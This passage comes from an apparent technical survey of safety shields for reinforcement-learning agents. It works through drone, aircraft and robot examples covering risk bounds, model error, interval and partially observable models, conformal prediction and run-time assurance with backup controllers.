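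Twenty-nine successful flights are evidence only about the policy used in them, which may soon change if the agent keeps learning. A shield's proof covers every policy but depends on the model. Some methods combine a proof with statistical evidence, which introduces a second probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets one number for the required safety of an action and another for the confidence that a shield built from recorded data meets that requirement. Suppose a method has a 0.95 probability of producing a shield that limits the risk of a crash to 0.1 per flight. In the remaining cases, the drone might always crash. Before anyone collects the data, the overall risk could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

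### How bad the harm is, and who suffers it

The FAA lowers the permitted probability of a failure as its consequences get worse. The limits below are orders of magnitude, and manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures.

| Severity | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
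| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

A shield with a single set of bad states and a single bound can't distinguish between minor and serious harms. If the set includes both a late delivery and a collision with a pedestrian, a bound of 0.05 is needlessly strict for the first and far too lax for the second. The designer could set a separate bound for each kind of harm, or rule out the worst kind entirely and allow some risk of the others.

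The FAA's categories don't separately consider whether the harm can be undone, but this affects which unit is appropriate. If a drone sometimes lands on the wrong roof, its operator can recover each time, so the average number of such landings per 1,000 flights is a sensible measure. The operator can also learn from the first few and tighten the shield. If the harm is permanent, even one occurrence is unacceptable, so the relevant measure is the probability that it happens at any point during the deployment. To keep that probability within 0.01 over 10,000 flights, the risk per flight can be only about one in a million.

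The people at risk may also assess the risk differently from the operator. Suppose each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a resident next to the depot. If 100 flights pass overhead each day, the resident's risk of injury is about 3.6 per cent per year, though the chance per flight may seem negligible to a customer who orders ten deliveries a year. Unlike the customer, the resident may get nothing in return and may never have agreed to the risk.

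The FAA asks manufacturers to consider people outside the aircraft, such as mechanics who could get an electric shock or ground crew near a door that moves unexpectedly. The reward in a learning problem doesn't have to account for these people. It can include the price of a lost drone but leave out injury to the person underneath, so increasing the operator's reward may put that person at greater risk. A yearly bound on the risk to each person would show how much risk the resident bears, and the designer could use it to calculate a limit for each flight.

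## Whether the model of the environment is right

A shield's guarantee applies to its model, and the real environment may differ. In the version of the drone map on which all the cells north of row B are safe, the zero-risk shield lets the drone fly north from 3A, because in the model this move can only end in 3B or 4B. If a strong gust can carry the real drone two cells to the east, into the building in 5B, the drone can crash on its first move. The proof is still correct, since no run in the model reaches a bad state. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield can't protect the agent from it.

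### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

The strong gust is a missing transition, something that can happen in reality but not in the model. A model can also include every possible transition but give some of them the wrong probability.

Wrong probabilities affect a shield that allows some risk, but not the zero-risk shield, which never uses them. On the map with buildings in 5A, 5B and 5C, flying north from 3A has a minimal risk of 0.0025 when the wind's probability is 0.05. If the true probability is 0.2, the risk is 0.2², or 0.04. A shield with a risk limit of 0.01 that still used the 0.05 figure would allow the move, even though its true risk is four times the limit.

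A transition missing from the model invalidates both absolute and probabilistic guarantees. If the strong gust occurs on one flight in 50, flying north from 3A has a risk of at least 0.02, but every shield built from the model treats that risk as zero because the model omits the gust.

Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible. A gust that occurs on one move in 1,000 is absent from a record of 1,000 moves with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A program that estimates probabilities from observed frequencies would then set the gust's probability to zero. Several recent methods therefore require the designer to list every possible transition in advance, and use data only to estimate the probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this much more realistic than assuming that the designer knows the exact probabilities.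 The claim is plausible for wind on a grid, where physics limits how far a gust can push a drone, but it is harder to list everything that pedestrians and other drones might do.

A designer who suspects that the list is incomplete can add a crash with a small probability q to every action, to represent whatever the model leaves out. Over a flight of h steps, this adds at most hq to the risk. With q = 0.0001 and 200 steps, a bound of 0.1 becomes 0.12. But it takes about 30,000 moves without an unmodelled event to support a q of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. This method doesn't work for an absolute guarantee, because the opponent in the safety game would choose the crash at the first opportunity.

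### Why learning the model is dangerous

An agent cannot always correct its model safely by exploring. Suppose two environments differ only in one action, which is fatal in the first and harmless in the second. Until the agent takes this action, everything it observes is equally likely in both environments, so an agent without prior knowledge is equally likely to try the action in either one. If it never tries the action, it stays safe but may miss the only route to its goal.

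When an action is only sometimes fatal, one attempt isn't enough to estimate its risk. To measure the wind in 4B, the drone has to fly north from there many times, and with a wind probability of 0.05 it crashes on average once in 20 attempts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting conflict. Designers want a final policy that is safe and earns a high reward, but they also want few violations during training. Avoiding violations requires cautious exploration, which may keep the agent from discovering a faster or even safer route. Computing a shield after all the data has been collected doesn't resolve this conflict, because the agent is unprotected during collection.

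Prior knowledge can reduce the danger. If the designer knows that the wind is the same everywhere, the drone can measure it over open ground. A simulator or records of flights by human pilots can also help. The methods below that estimate transition probabilities count outcomes separately for each state and action, so they could not use flights over open ground to estimate the wind in 4B.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

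An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes these ranges from recorded runs. Let K be the number of transitions and δ the acceptable probability that at least one range misses the true value. The method divides δ equally among the transitions. For an action with N recorded attempts, it then takes the estimated probability of each outcome and adds and subtracts a margin of

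η = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)).

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. The lower end of the range stays above zero for any transition the designer has listed as possible, even if the data contain no example of it.

Suppose the drone's model has 100 transitions, δ is 0.05, and the wind blew the drone off course on 5 per cent of the recorded attempts. The table shows the highest risk of flying north from 3A that fits the data if the two relevant moves, north from 3A and north from 4B, were each attempted the stated number of times.

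| Attempts at each move | Range for the wind's probability | Highest risk of north from 3A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | just above 0 to 0.254 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | just above 0 to 0.114 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 to 0.070 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.044 to 0.056 | 0.0032 |

With a limit of 0.01, the shield forbids the move until there are about 1,660 attempts at each, although the true risk is only 0.0025. A real drone that had to make all those attempts would crash about 83 times in 4B alone.

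The shield calculates the highest risk with the same recursion as for V_min, except that for each action it uses whichever probabilities within the ranges add up to 1 and make the risk highest. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, those are among the options considered, so the real minimal risk is never higher than the calculated one for any state or action. The ranges are all correct at once with probability at least 0.95, so the shield's risk limits are too.

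### Combining confidence with a safety bound

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this kind of statistical confidence with a bound on the whole run by adapting their budget shield to sets of possible probabilities. The average of the new budgets must stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities the model allows. Suppose the drone is in 3A with a budget of 0.02, and the wind's probability lies between 0.03 and 0.07. Cell 4B then needs a budget of at least 0.07, and the budget in 3B can be at most about 0.016. If the probability were known to be 0.05, the budget in 3B could be up to about 0.018.

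Now let the confidence be 0.95 and the whole-run bound ν be 0.1. The previous section put the overall risk for these numbers at up to 0.145, counting every flight with a faulty shield as a crash. The overall probability of a safe flight is therefore at least

0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

This figure is an average over all the data sets the designer might have collected. For the data set actually collected, each flight is safe with probability at least 0.9 if the ranges are right, but there is no bound if they are wrong.

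The statistical risk doesn't accumulate with further flights, because they all use the same ranges. If the flights are independent once the shield is fixed, the probability that ten flights are all safe is at least 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.33. Calculating 0.855¹⁰ would give only 0.21, because it counts the statistical risk once per flight. But an error in the shared ranges can affect every drone in a fleet on the same day.

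Raising the confidence takes relatively little extra data: in the example with 100 transitions, going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about 19 per cent more for the same margins, and raises the overall figure from 0.855 to 0.891. However, a higher confidence does not account for changes in the environment. If the records come from summer flights and the wind is stronger in winter, the true probability may lie outside its range even though the statistics were done correctly.

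Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for the level of confidence in the learned model. As the number of samples grows, the learned model approaches the true MDP and the shield stops blocking safe policies unnecessarily. In their experiments, the shields kept agents safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and the agents' returns improved with more samples. Shields that used single estimates of these probabilities instead of ranges sometimes broke the safety bound.

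### Learning from a fixed set of records

Offline reinforcement learning avoids dangerous exploration by training the agent only on records of an existing policy, called the baseline. One common method improves on the baseline only where there are enough data. For state-action pairs that rarely occur in the records, it copies the baseline, which is a problem if the baseline is unsafe there.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies a shield to both the baseline policy and the search for a better one. It removes forbidden actions from the baseline, divides their probability equally among the allowed ones, and restricts the search to allowed actions. The designer must supply the list of possible transitions, the bad states and, in this version, the target states that the agent should reach. The paper proves that, with the chosen confidence, every action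 the shield allows meets the risk limit in the real environment. This theorem covers the risk from the current state onward, so it doesn't bound the risk of the whole run.

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. A designer can check this once the ranges are available, and in states with no such action, the shield falls back on the safest ones. But the data can't confirm the assumption that the list of transitions is complete.

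The paper tested two offline learning methods, with and without a shield, in four simulated environments:

- a set of randomly generated MDPs with traps;
- a boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall;
- an 8-by-8 grid of slippery ice with holes;
- a 7-by-7 Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states.

The risk limit was 0.01 in Pac-Man and 0.2 elsewhere, and the confidence was 0.9 throughout. Each experiment ran 1,000 times with new data.

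The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs, for every size of data set. On the ice, agents with little data didn't reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded agents stayed away from the holes, while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

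In some environments, the shielded baseline earned less with more data. When data are scarce, the ranges are wide and the calculated risks are high, so the shield is much stricter than its nominal limit. More data narrow the ranges, and more actions then pass the same limit, including some that lower the baseline's reward. A limit that works well with few records may therefore be too lax once more are collected.

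### Updating the shield during training

A fixed set of records may not cover the routes a new agent takes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore estimates the probabilities while the agent trains. The designer again lists the possible transitions. The program counts how often each one occurs and recalculates the ranges and the shield after every 1,000 episodes.

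At first the ranges of estimated risk are wide, so nearly every action looks dangerous. If the shield blocks an action for lack of data, the agent never collects the data that could show it to be safe. One remedy is to judge each action by the lower end of its range. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield, which uses the upper end, blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it until there is evidence of danger. The paper's main method uses cautious estimates, but at each step, with probability 0.05, it lets the agent choose at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. This happens about five times in an episode of 100 steps. Limiting the random choices to permitted actions was safer in principle, but the agent then tended to stop exploring once the shield had approved one route.

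The default method also replaces the Hoeffding ranges with narrower ones, which start from an initial guess and are updated with each observation. These converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough, but they have no stated confidence after a finite number of trials. Because of this and the unshielded steps, the paper's evidence of safety is experimental, and no theorem bounds the number of violations during training.

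The experiments used five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. In three of them, an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft, an ant had to walk around a predatory antlion, and an agent had to reach goals among sinkholes. In another, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one, and in the last, it had to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well. The shield used a 100-step lookahead and a limit of 0.05. For each of three update schedules, the table gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode, both averaged over 100 training runs.

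| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0% | 5.12; 0% | 5.12; 0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32; 0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

No schedule for updating the shield was best everywhere. More frequent updates made the final policy safer near the gravity well but less safe near the antlion. Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent must adapt its policy, and its reward often dropped for a while afterwards.

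In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. But in the aircraft task, the final policy's risk exceeded 0.05 under all three schedules. The shield rarely found an action within its limit in that task, so it mostly fell back on the actions that looked safest. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and frequent use had narrowed the probability ranges along it. A better route with few visits still had wide ranges, so the cautious shield rated it as more dangerous and kept the agent on the imperfect one.

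### Shielding without a model

*ProSh* needs neither a list of transitions nor earlier records. It assigns a cost to every violation and limits the expected total cost, discounted by a factor γ per step. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The shield then uses these estimates to apply budget rules like those for a known model.

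The paper proves that the expected discounted cost is at most the initial budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so the extra term is 400Δ. With a budget of 10, an error of 0.025 in a single state raises the bound from 10 to 20.

The theorem relies on an assumption that nobody can check in advance. To find Δ, a designer would need the true minimal cost of every action, which would make the critic unnecessary. *ProSh* mentions conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, but one of them is that the agent explores sufficiently, which again risks harmful actions. Random exploration also adds a term to the bound. If one action in 100 is random and a step costs at most 1, this term is about 134, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200.

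A limit on expected cost is a different guarantee from a limit on the probability of harm. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, a violation at step 200 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start, and each repeated violation in a run adds to the total.

The experiments, which covered six simulated robot tasks with three training runs per method on each, were more encouraging than the bound. In two tasks, a robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, a simple robot or a small car had to drive in circles or reach a goal while avoiding forbidden areas. The cost limit was 5 in the goal tasks and 10 in the others. *ProSh* stayed within the limit throughout training in both running tasks, and after a short initial phase in both circling tasks. In the goal tasks its average cost stayed below the limit, although the spread between runs extended above it for the car.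 A rival method, PPO-Saute, was safer in the goal tasks but earned almost no reward there. Three runs per task are too few to show much about rare failures.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* starts with more information, because the designer supplies the safety rules. It extends the probabilistic logic shield of Yang and colleagues from individual actions to longer routines called options, such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the probability that all its steps are safe. The rules give the safety of each step, and a critic learns to estimate the safety of the whole option from the routes the agent takes. For example, if the current step is safe with probability 0.99 and the critic estimates 0.9 for the remainder, it moves its estimate for the whole option toward 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The shield then makes safer options more likely, as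 the original does for actions.

The paper's theorem is that repeating this calculation with the true transition probabilities leads to exactly one set of values if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. An option's safety is therefore well defined, but the theorem does not limit the critic's error or the agent's risk. The claim that the method makes agents safer rests on experiments that assume correct rules, noise-free sensors and options the designer has already chosen.

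The tests used two maps of a simulated city, with ten training runs of 500,000 steps per method. On the larger map (43 by 43 cells), the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. A critic that learned during training reduced violations by 87 per cent compared with unshielded options and by 83 per cent compared with a method that adjusts a penalty for violations. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever it chose, so it had to brake early. There, the new method had 75 per cent fewer violations than a shield that looks only one step ahead.

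With a critic trained beforehand, that last figure rose to 98 per cent, and violations on the larger map fell almost to zero. On the smaller map, learning the critic during training therefore caused about ten times as many violations as starting with a trained one. But the trained critic also needs experience, which someone must first collect in a simulator or on the streets.

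## Whether the agent can see the true state

A shield needs the drone's current cell to determine which actions are allowed. A real drone has only sensor readings, and several cells may fit the same readings. An action that is safe in one of those cells may cause a crash in another.

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is an MDP with a set of possible observations and, for each state s and observation z, a probability O(z | s) of receiving z in s. The agent receives z instead of s, so its policy can depend only on its observations and past actions. From these it can calculate a belief, which gives the probability that each state is the current one.

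### Keeping every possible state in view

An absolute guarantee doesn't need the probabilities in the belief. It needs only the belief support, the set of states whose probability is above zero. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, update this set after every step. If the set is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set contains every state s′ that meets two conditions:

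- some state s in B has P(s′ | s, a) > 0;
- O(z | s′) > 0.

On the map with buildings only in 5A and 5B, suppose the drone's position sensor has failed. The drone takes off from 3A and flies north, which puts it in 3B or 4B. Flying north again is safe from both cells, but flying east from 4B can end in the building in 5B, so the shield allows only north. That move takes the drone to 3C, 4C or 5C. If the sensor recovers and shows column 4, the drone must be in 4C.

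Checking each cell separately is not always enough. Suppose there is also a building in 2C, and the drone is in either 2A or 3A. With a working sensor, it would be safe in both. Without one, it could fly north and end up in 2B, 3B or 4B, and it would not know which. From 2B it would then have to fly east to avoid 2C, and from 4B it would have to fly north to avoid 5B, so no second move is safe from all three cells. Flying east at the start could take it to 4A, where no action rules out a collision.

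The designer therefore solves the safety game on sets of states, where a set is bad if it contains a bad state. In the example, the algorithm marks {2B, 3B, 4B} in the first pass and {2A, 3A} in the second. If the model lists every possible transition and observation, the true state is always in the tracked set, and an agent that stays in unmarked sets never reaches a bad state.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) points out that the winning region again does not depend on the transition probabilities. Extra transitions in the model are still harmless if the agent only has to stay safe. If it must also reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the exact list of transitions, because a shield could otherwise rely on a helpful transition, such as a gust of wind, that never occurs.

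Looking around can sometimes give the agent back actions that the shield had forbidden. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot moves about, partly out of view. At one point the robot could be in so many places that the shield forbids moving south or east. The agent then scans the whole grid, which shrinks the set of possible states.

### Training with and without the shield

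Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid tasks. In one, a rover has to cross a grid using only noisy readings of its position and battery level. In another, called Obstacle, the agent walks through a maze of traps without knowing its starting cell or how far each move will take it. It observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks for an agent that trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm.

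| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agent broke the rule in 63 per cent of its training episodes. The zeros again follow from the proof. The last row is more surprising, because the agent that gradually lost its shield had learned to hardly need it. Its five violations would still be too many in a setting where each one caused a death.

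The researchers also gave unshielded agents the set of possible states as an extra input. These agents learned faster but still took unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the work by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, describes one such case in Obstacle. The agent could be in any of several cells, and it estimated the value of going south at 784, against 733 for west, the next best move. South was much better in some of the cells but risked a collision in others, so the shield would have forbidden it. The unshielded agent went south twice and hit an obstacle, which carried a penalty of 1,000.

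The shield also made rewards easier to find. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 with it. In the task with the faster robot, a random agent reached the door 1 per cent of the time without a shield and only 8 per cent with one.

### What a computer can decide

A map of 36 cells has 2³⁶ − 1, or about 69 billion, non-empty sets of cells. With two drones there are 1,296 joint positions and about 10³⁹⁰ sets. Carr and colleagues report that computing a zero-risk policy for a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in the size of the input. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can compute such a policy quickly for every POMDP.

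Many POMDPs are easier than the worst case, and Carr and colleagues computed each of their shields within a few minutes. Their method searches for a large winning region, though not necessarily the largest. A smaller region is just as safe, but its shield blocks more actions.

Another approach is to divide the model. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the Obstacle maze into smaller areas, computes a shield for each, and allows an action only if every shield permits it. For a maze with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. With 401 states, the undivided method ran out of time, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also computes winning regions for smaller models, and uses them to restrict an agent that plans by simulating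 possible futures.

If the designer accepts some risk, the problem gets harder. Suppose we ask whether any policy gets the drone to the depot without a crash with probability at least 0.9, however long it takes. Questions of this kind are undecidable for POMDPs in general: no algorithm can answer all of them correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Carr and colleagues credit the result to Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (1999). The exact probabilities matter when the allowed risk is 0.1, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs to consider, rather than the finitely many sets of states that matter for zero risk.

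A fixed horizon makes the question decidable because the number of possible histories is then finite, though it can still be enormous. With four actions and three possible observations, there are 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, histories of 20 steps. Undecidability only rules out a method that always settles whether a policy meeting the bound exists. A designer may still find a policy for a particular drone and prove that it meets the bound.

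### Conformal prediction

When the sensor is a camera, the model would have to include the probability of every possible image in every state, and nobody can write all of those probabilities down. Engineers instead train a neural network to estimate the state from the image. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and a shield that relies on it then checks actions against the wrong state.

Conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. A standard version works as follows:

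1. Collect n images with known states that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A high score means a bad estimate.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, predict every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

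With 825 calibration images and α = 0.05, q is the 785th-lowest score. The method assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 826 positions in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 785 with probability 785/826, or just over 0.95, and the predicted set then contains the true state. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but an inaccurate network produces large sets.

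### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use sets of possible states, predicted from images, to shield an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They first compute an ordinary shield with a risk limit on each action, as if the aircraft's position were known. When an image arrives, the conformal shield allows only the actions that the ordinary shield allows in every state in the predicted set.

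In the experiment, a small wheeled robot in a simulator represented the aircraft. The researchers took 5,500 images of 240 by 320 pixels from random positions and used 15 per cent of them for calibration. The model had 15 states (five distances from the centre line, each with three headings) and three actions: left, right and straight on. The shield used a five-step horizon and a risk limit of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the coverage, 1 − α, was 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995. Each run lasted up to 30 steps. It failed if the aircraft left the taxiway or turned too far, and got stuck if the shield allowed no action.

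Higher coverage led to fewer failures. It also led to more stuck runs, because larger sets are more likely to contain two states that need opposite corrections. At 0.95 coverage, the conformal shield completed more runs than an ordinary shield that used the network's single estimate. At the higher levels, it failed less often than the ordinary shield but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a stuck aircraft has a safe fallback, such as stopping and calling a human operator.

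Scarbro and colleagues bound the probability of failure only for an aircraft that always knows its state and never gets stuck. With a risk limit of ε on each action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound reaches 0.96 after 30 steps when ε = 0.1. They leave even a single-action guarantee for the aircraft with the camera to future work, because the calibration images don't come from the positions a shielded aircraft would visit.

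### From one image to twenty

Suppose the calibration data were perfect and each set contained the true state with probability 0.95. If the misses are independent, all 20 sets in a 20-step run contain the true state with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To raise this to 0.95, the coverage for each image would have to be about 0.9974, and the sets would grow accordingly.

0.36 is not the probability of a safe run, because a miss does no harm if the action is safe in the true state anyway. Scarbro and colleagues' shield builds a new set from each image, so one miss affects only one decision. A designer could shrink the sets by removing states that the aircraft could not have reached from the previous set, as Carr and colleagues do, but then a single miss could exclude the true state from every later set.

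If the misses are not independent, the probability of a run without a miss can be higher or lower than 0.36. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera throughout 5 per cent of runs, and the predicted set misses the true state in every image from those runs and in none from the others. Coverage for each image is still 0.95, and the probability of a run without a miss is also 0.95. If every run instead contains exactly one miss, coverage is the same but that probability is 0. Coverage of 0.95 for each image is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.95 for the whole run. The dazzled runs may also be the most dangerous, since 20 wrong sets in a row leave the aircraft no chance to correct its course.

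The 0.95 is also an average over all images. If 90 per cent of the calibration images come from near the centre line, where coverage is 0.99, coverage near the edge can be as low as 0.6 and the average will still be 0.95. If the deployed aircraft spends 30 per cent of its time near the edge, its average coverage falls to about 0.87, even though the network and the taxiway have not changed.

### Error rates for each state

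Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this dependence on where the aircraft spends its time. They treat the network's output as the observation in a POMDP and estimate, separately for each true state, how often the network gives each answer. They use a range for each of these probabilities, as in an interval MDP. For example, if none of 100 images from one state led to a particular wrong answer, a 95 per cent range for the probability of that error runs from 0 to 0.036. They assume that the probabilities of the aircraft's movements are known exactly.

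With ranges, the same history is compatible with many beliefs. The shield allows an action only if, under every one of them, the action is safe with probability at least β. To apply the numbers of a worked example by Scarbro and Mangal to the drone, suppose it is hovering in 3B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in 4B. The network reports "clear to the east" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in 3B and 0.2 to 0.4 in 4B. After such a report, the lowest possible probability of 3B is

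(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. Flying east is safe only from 3B, so the shield allows it if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. Carr and colleagues' shield would block it as long as 4B remained possible at all.

Calculating exactly over all beliefs is too slow, so the shield uses a larger set of beliefs that is easier to compute. As a result, it may block more actions than necessary. If the ranges are right and safe actions carry no further risk, a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least β^H, which is again 0.36 for β = 0.95 and H = 20. In a taxiing simulation with those values, 66 per cent of runs avoided failure, well above the guaranteed minimum of 36 per cent.

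Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on a 20-step taxiing task and a 25-step version of Obstacle in which 50 states produce only three different observations. Each result comes from 200 runs. For shields with a threshold β, they set β to minimise failures.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Stuck | Completed | Obstacle: failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
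| Every possible state (Carr and colleagues) | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| One belief from estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| All beliefs within the ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

The shield that considers every possible state was useless in both tasks. In the taxiing task, the network can confuse so many positions that the winning region was empty, so the absolute guarantee never applied. Such a shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49. This matters much less when observations nearly identify the state. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent completed 98.5 per cent of runs with the same shield.

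The shield with ranges failed less often than the single-belief shield, but it got stuck more often and was much slower. With β = 0.9, the single-belief shield completed 63 per cent of the taxiing runs, failed in 36 per cent and got stuck in 1 per cent. It took about 9 microseconds per decision, while the shield with ranges took 83 milliseconds, which was too slow for the pole task.

Another test used the simulated images from the 2025 study and included the conformal shield. At a coverage of 0.995, 12.5 per cent of its runs failed, 85.5 per cent got stuck and 2 per cent succeeded. At 0.95, none got stuck but 75 per cent failed. At its safest setting, the shield with ranges failed in 32 per cent of runs and succeeded in 22 per cent. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, which probably explains much of the difference. No shield came close to performing well enough for an airport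 to accept it.

### When conditions drift

The comparison also assumed that the network makes errors at the same rates in use as in the data. Estimating the rates separately for each state protects the guarantee if the aircraft visits different positions, but rain on the lens changes the rates themselves. The estimated ranges can cover a small change, but if an error with an estimated rate between 0 and 0.036 occurs at a rate of 0.2 in rain, the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of a run in which low sun spoils every image.

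A designer can add the weather to the state and collect labelled images for each type of weather. This makes the model larger and helps only with weather the designer anticipated. Collecting more images in dry conditions makes the shield less tolerant of rain, because the extra data narrows the ranges around the dry-weather rates.

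## Continuous motion and unbounded noise

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and no table can list the allowed actions for each of them. Speed also affects safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

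A car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum deceleration a, can stop in time if d is at least v²/(2a). With a = 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 25 metres. The combinations of distance and speed that meet this condition form a safe set, which plays the same role as the winning region on the grid. Most vehicles have no such simple formula, so engineers divide the states into cells, keep a backup controller ready, or use a barrier function.

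### Dividing the states into cells

A designer can divide distance into intervals of 1 metre and speed into intervals of 1 m/s, and treat each combination, or cell, as one state. For each cell and action, a program lists every cell the car could enter from any point in that cell, including those it passes through between decisions. The result is a finite safety game, which the usual algorithm can solve.

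Rounding makes the shield stricter because the shield has to treat all cars in the same cell alike. A car at 25.9 metres and 19.1 m/s needs only 22.8 metres to stop, but its cell also contains cars at 25 metres and almost 20 m/s, which have no distance to spare.

Smaller cells reduce this error but increase the number of states. With 100 intervals for each variable, the car has 10,000 cells. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified aircraft model with eight variables and a quadrotor model with 13. At the same resolution, these would have 10¹⁶ and 10²⁶ cells, far more than the billions of states that current methods for finite models can handle.

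### Keeping a backup controller ready

In the Simplex design, a complicated primary controller, such as a neural network, drives the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified backup controller while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, the monitor checks it ten times per second, and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car could travel 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if the wall is less than 27.8 metres away.

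Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. This suits an agent that is still learning.

For an aircraft, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. Singletary and colleagues count the state as safe if the simulated aircraft meets two conditions:

- It stays within all its limits for the next T seconds.
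- By the end of that time, it has reached a small set of states in which the backup can keep it forever.

An aircraft that starts in such a state can always stay in one by following the backup. Each check requires only one simulation and no table of cells. But the safe set depends on the backup. If the backup can only brake, the monitor will stop a car that could have steered around a wall.

### Barrier functions

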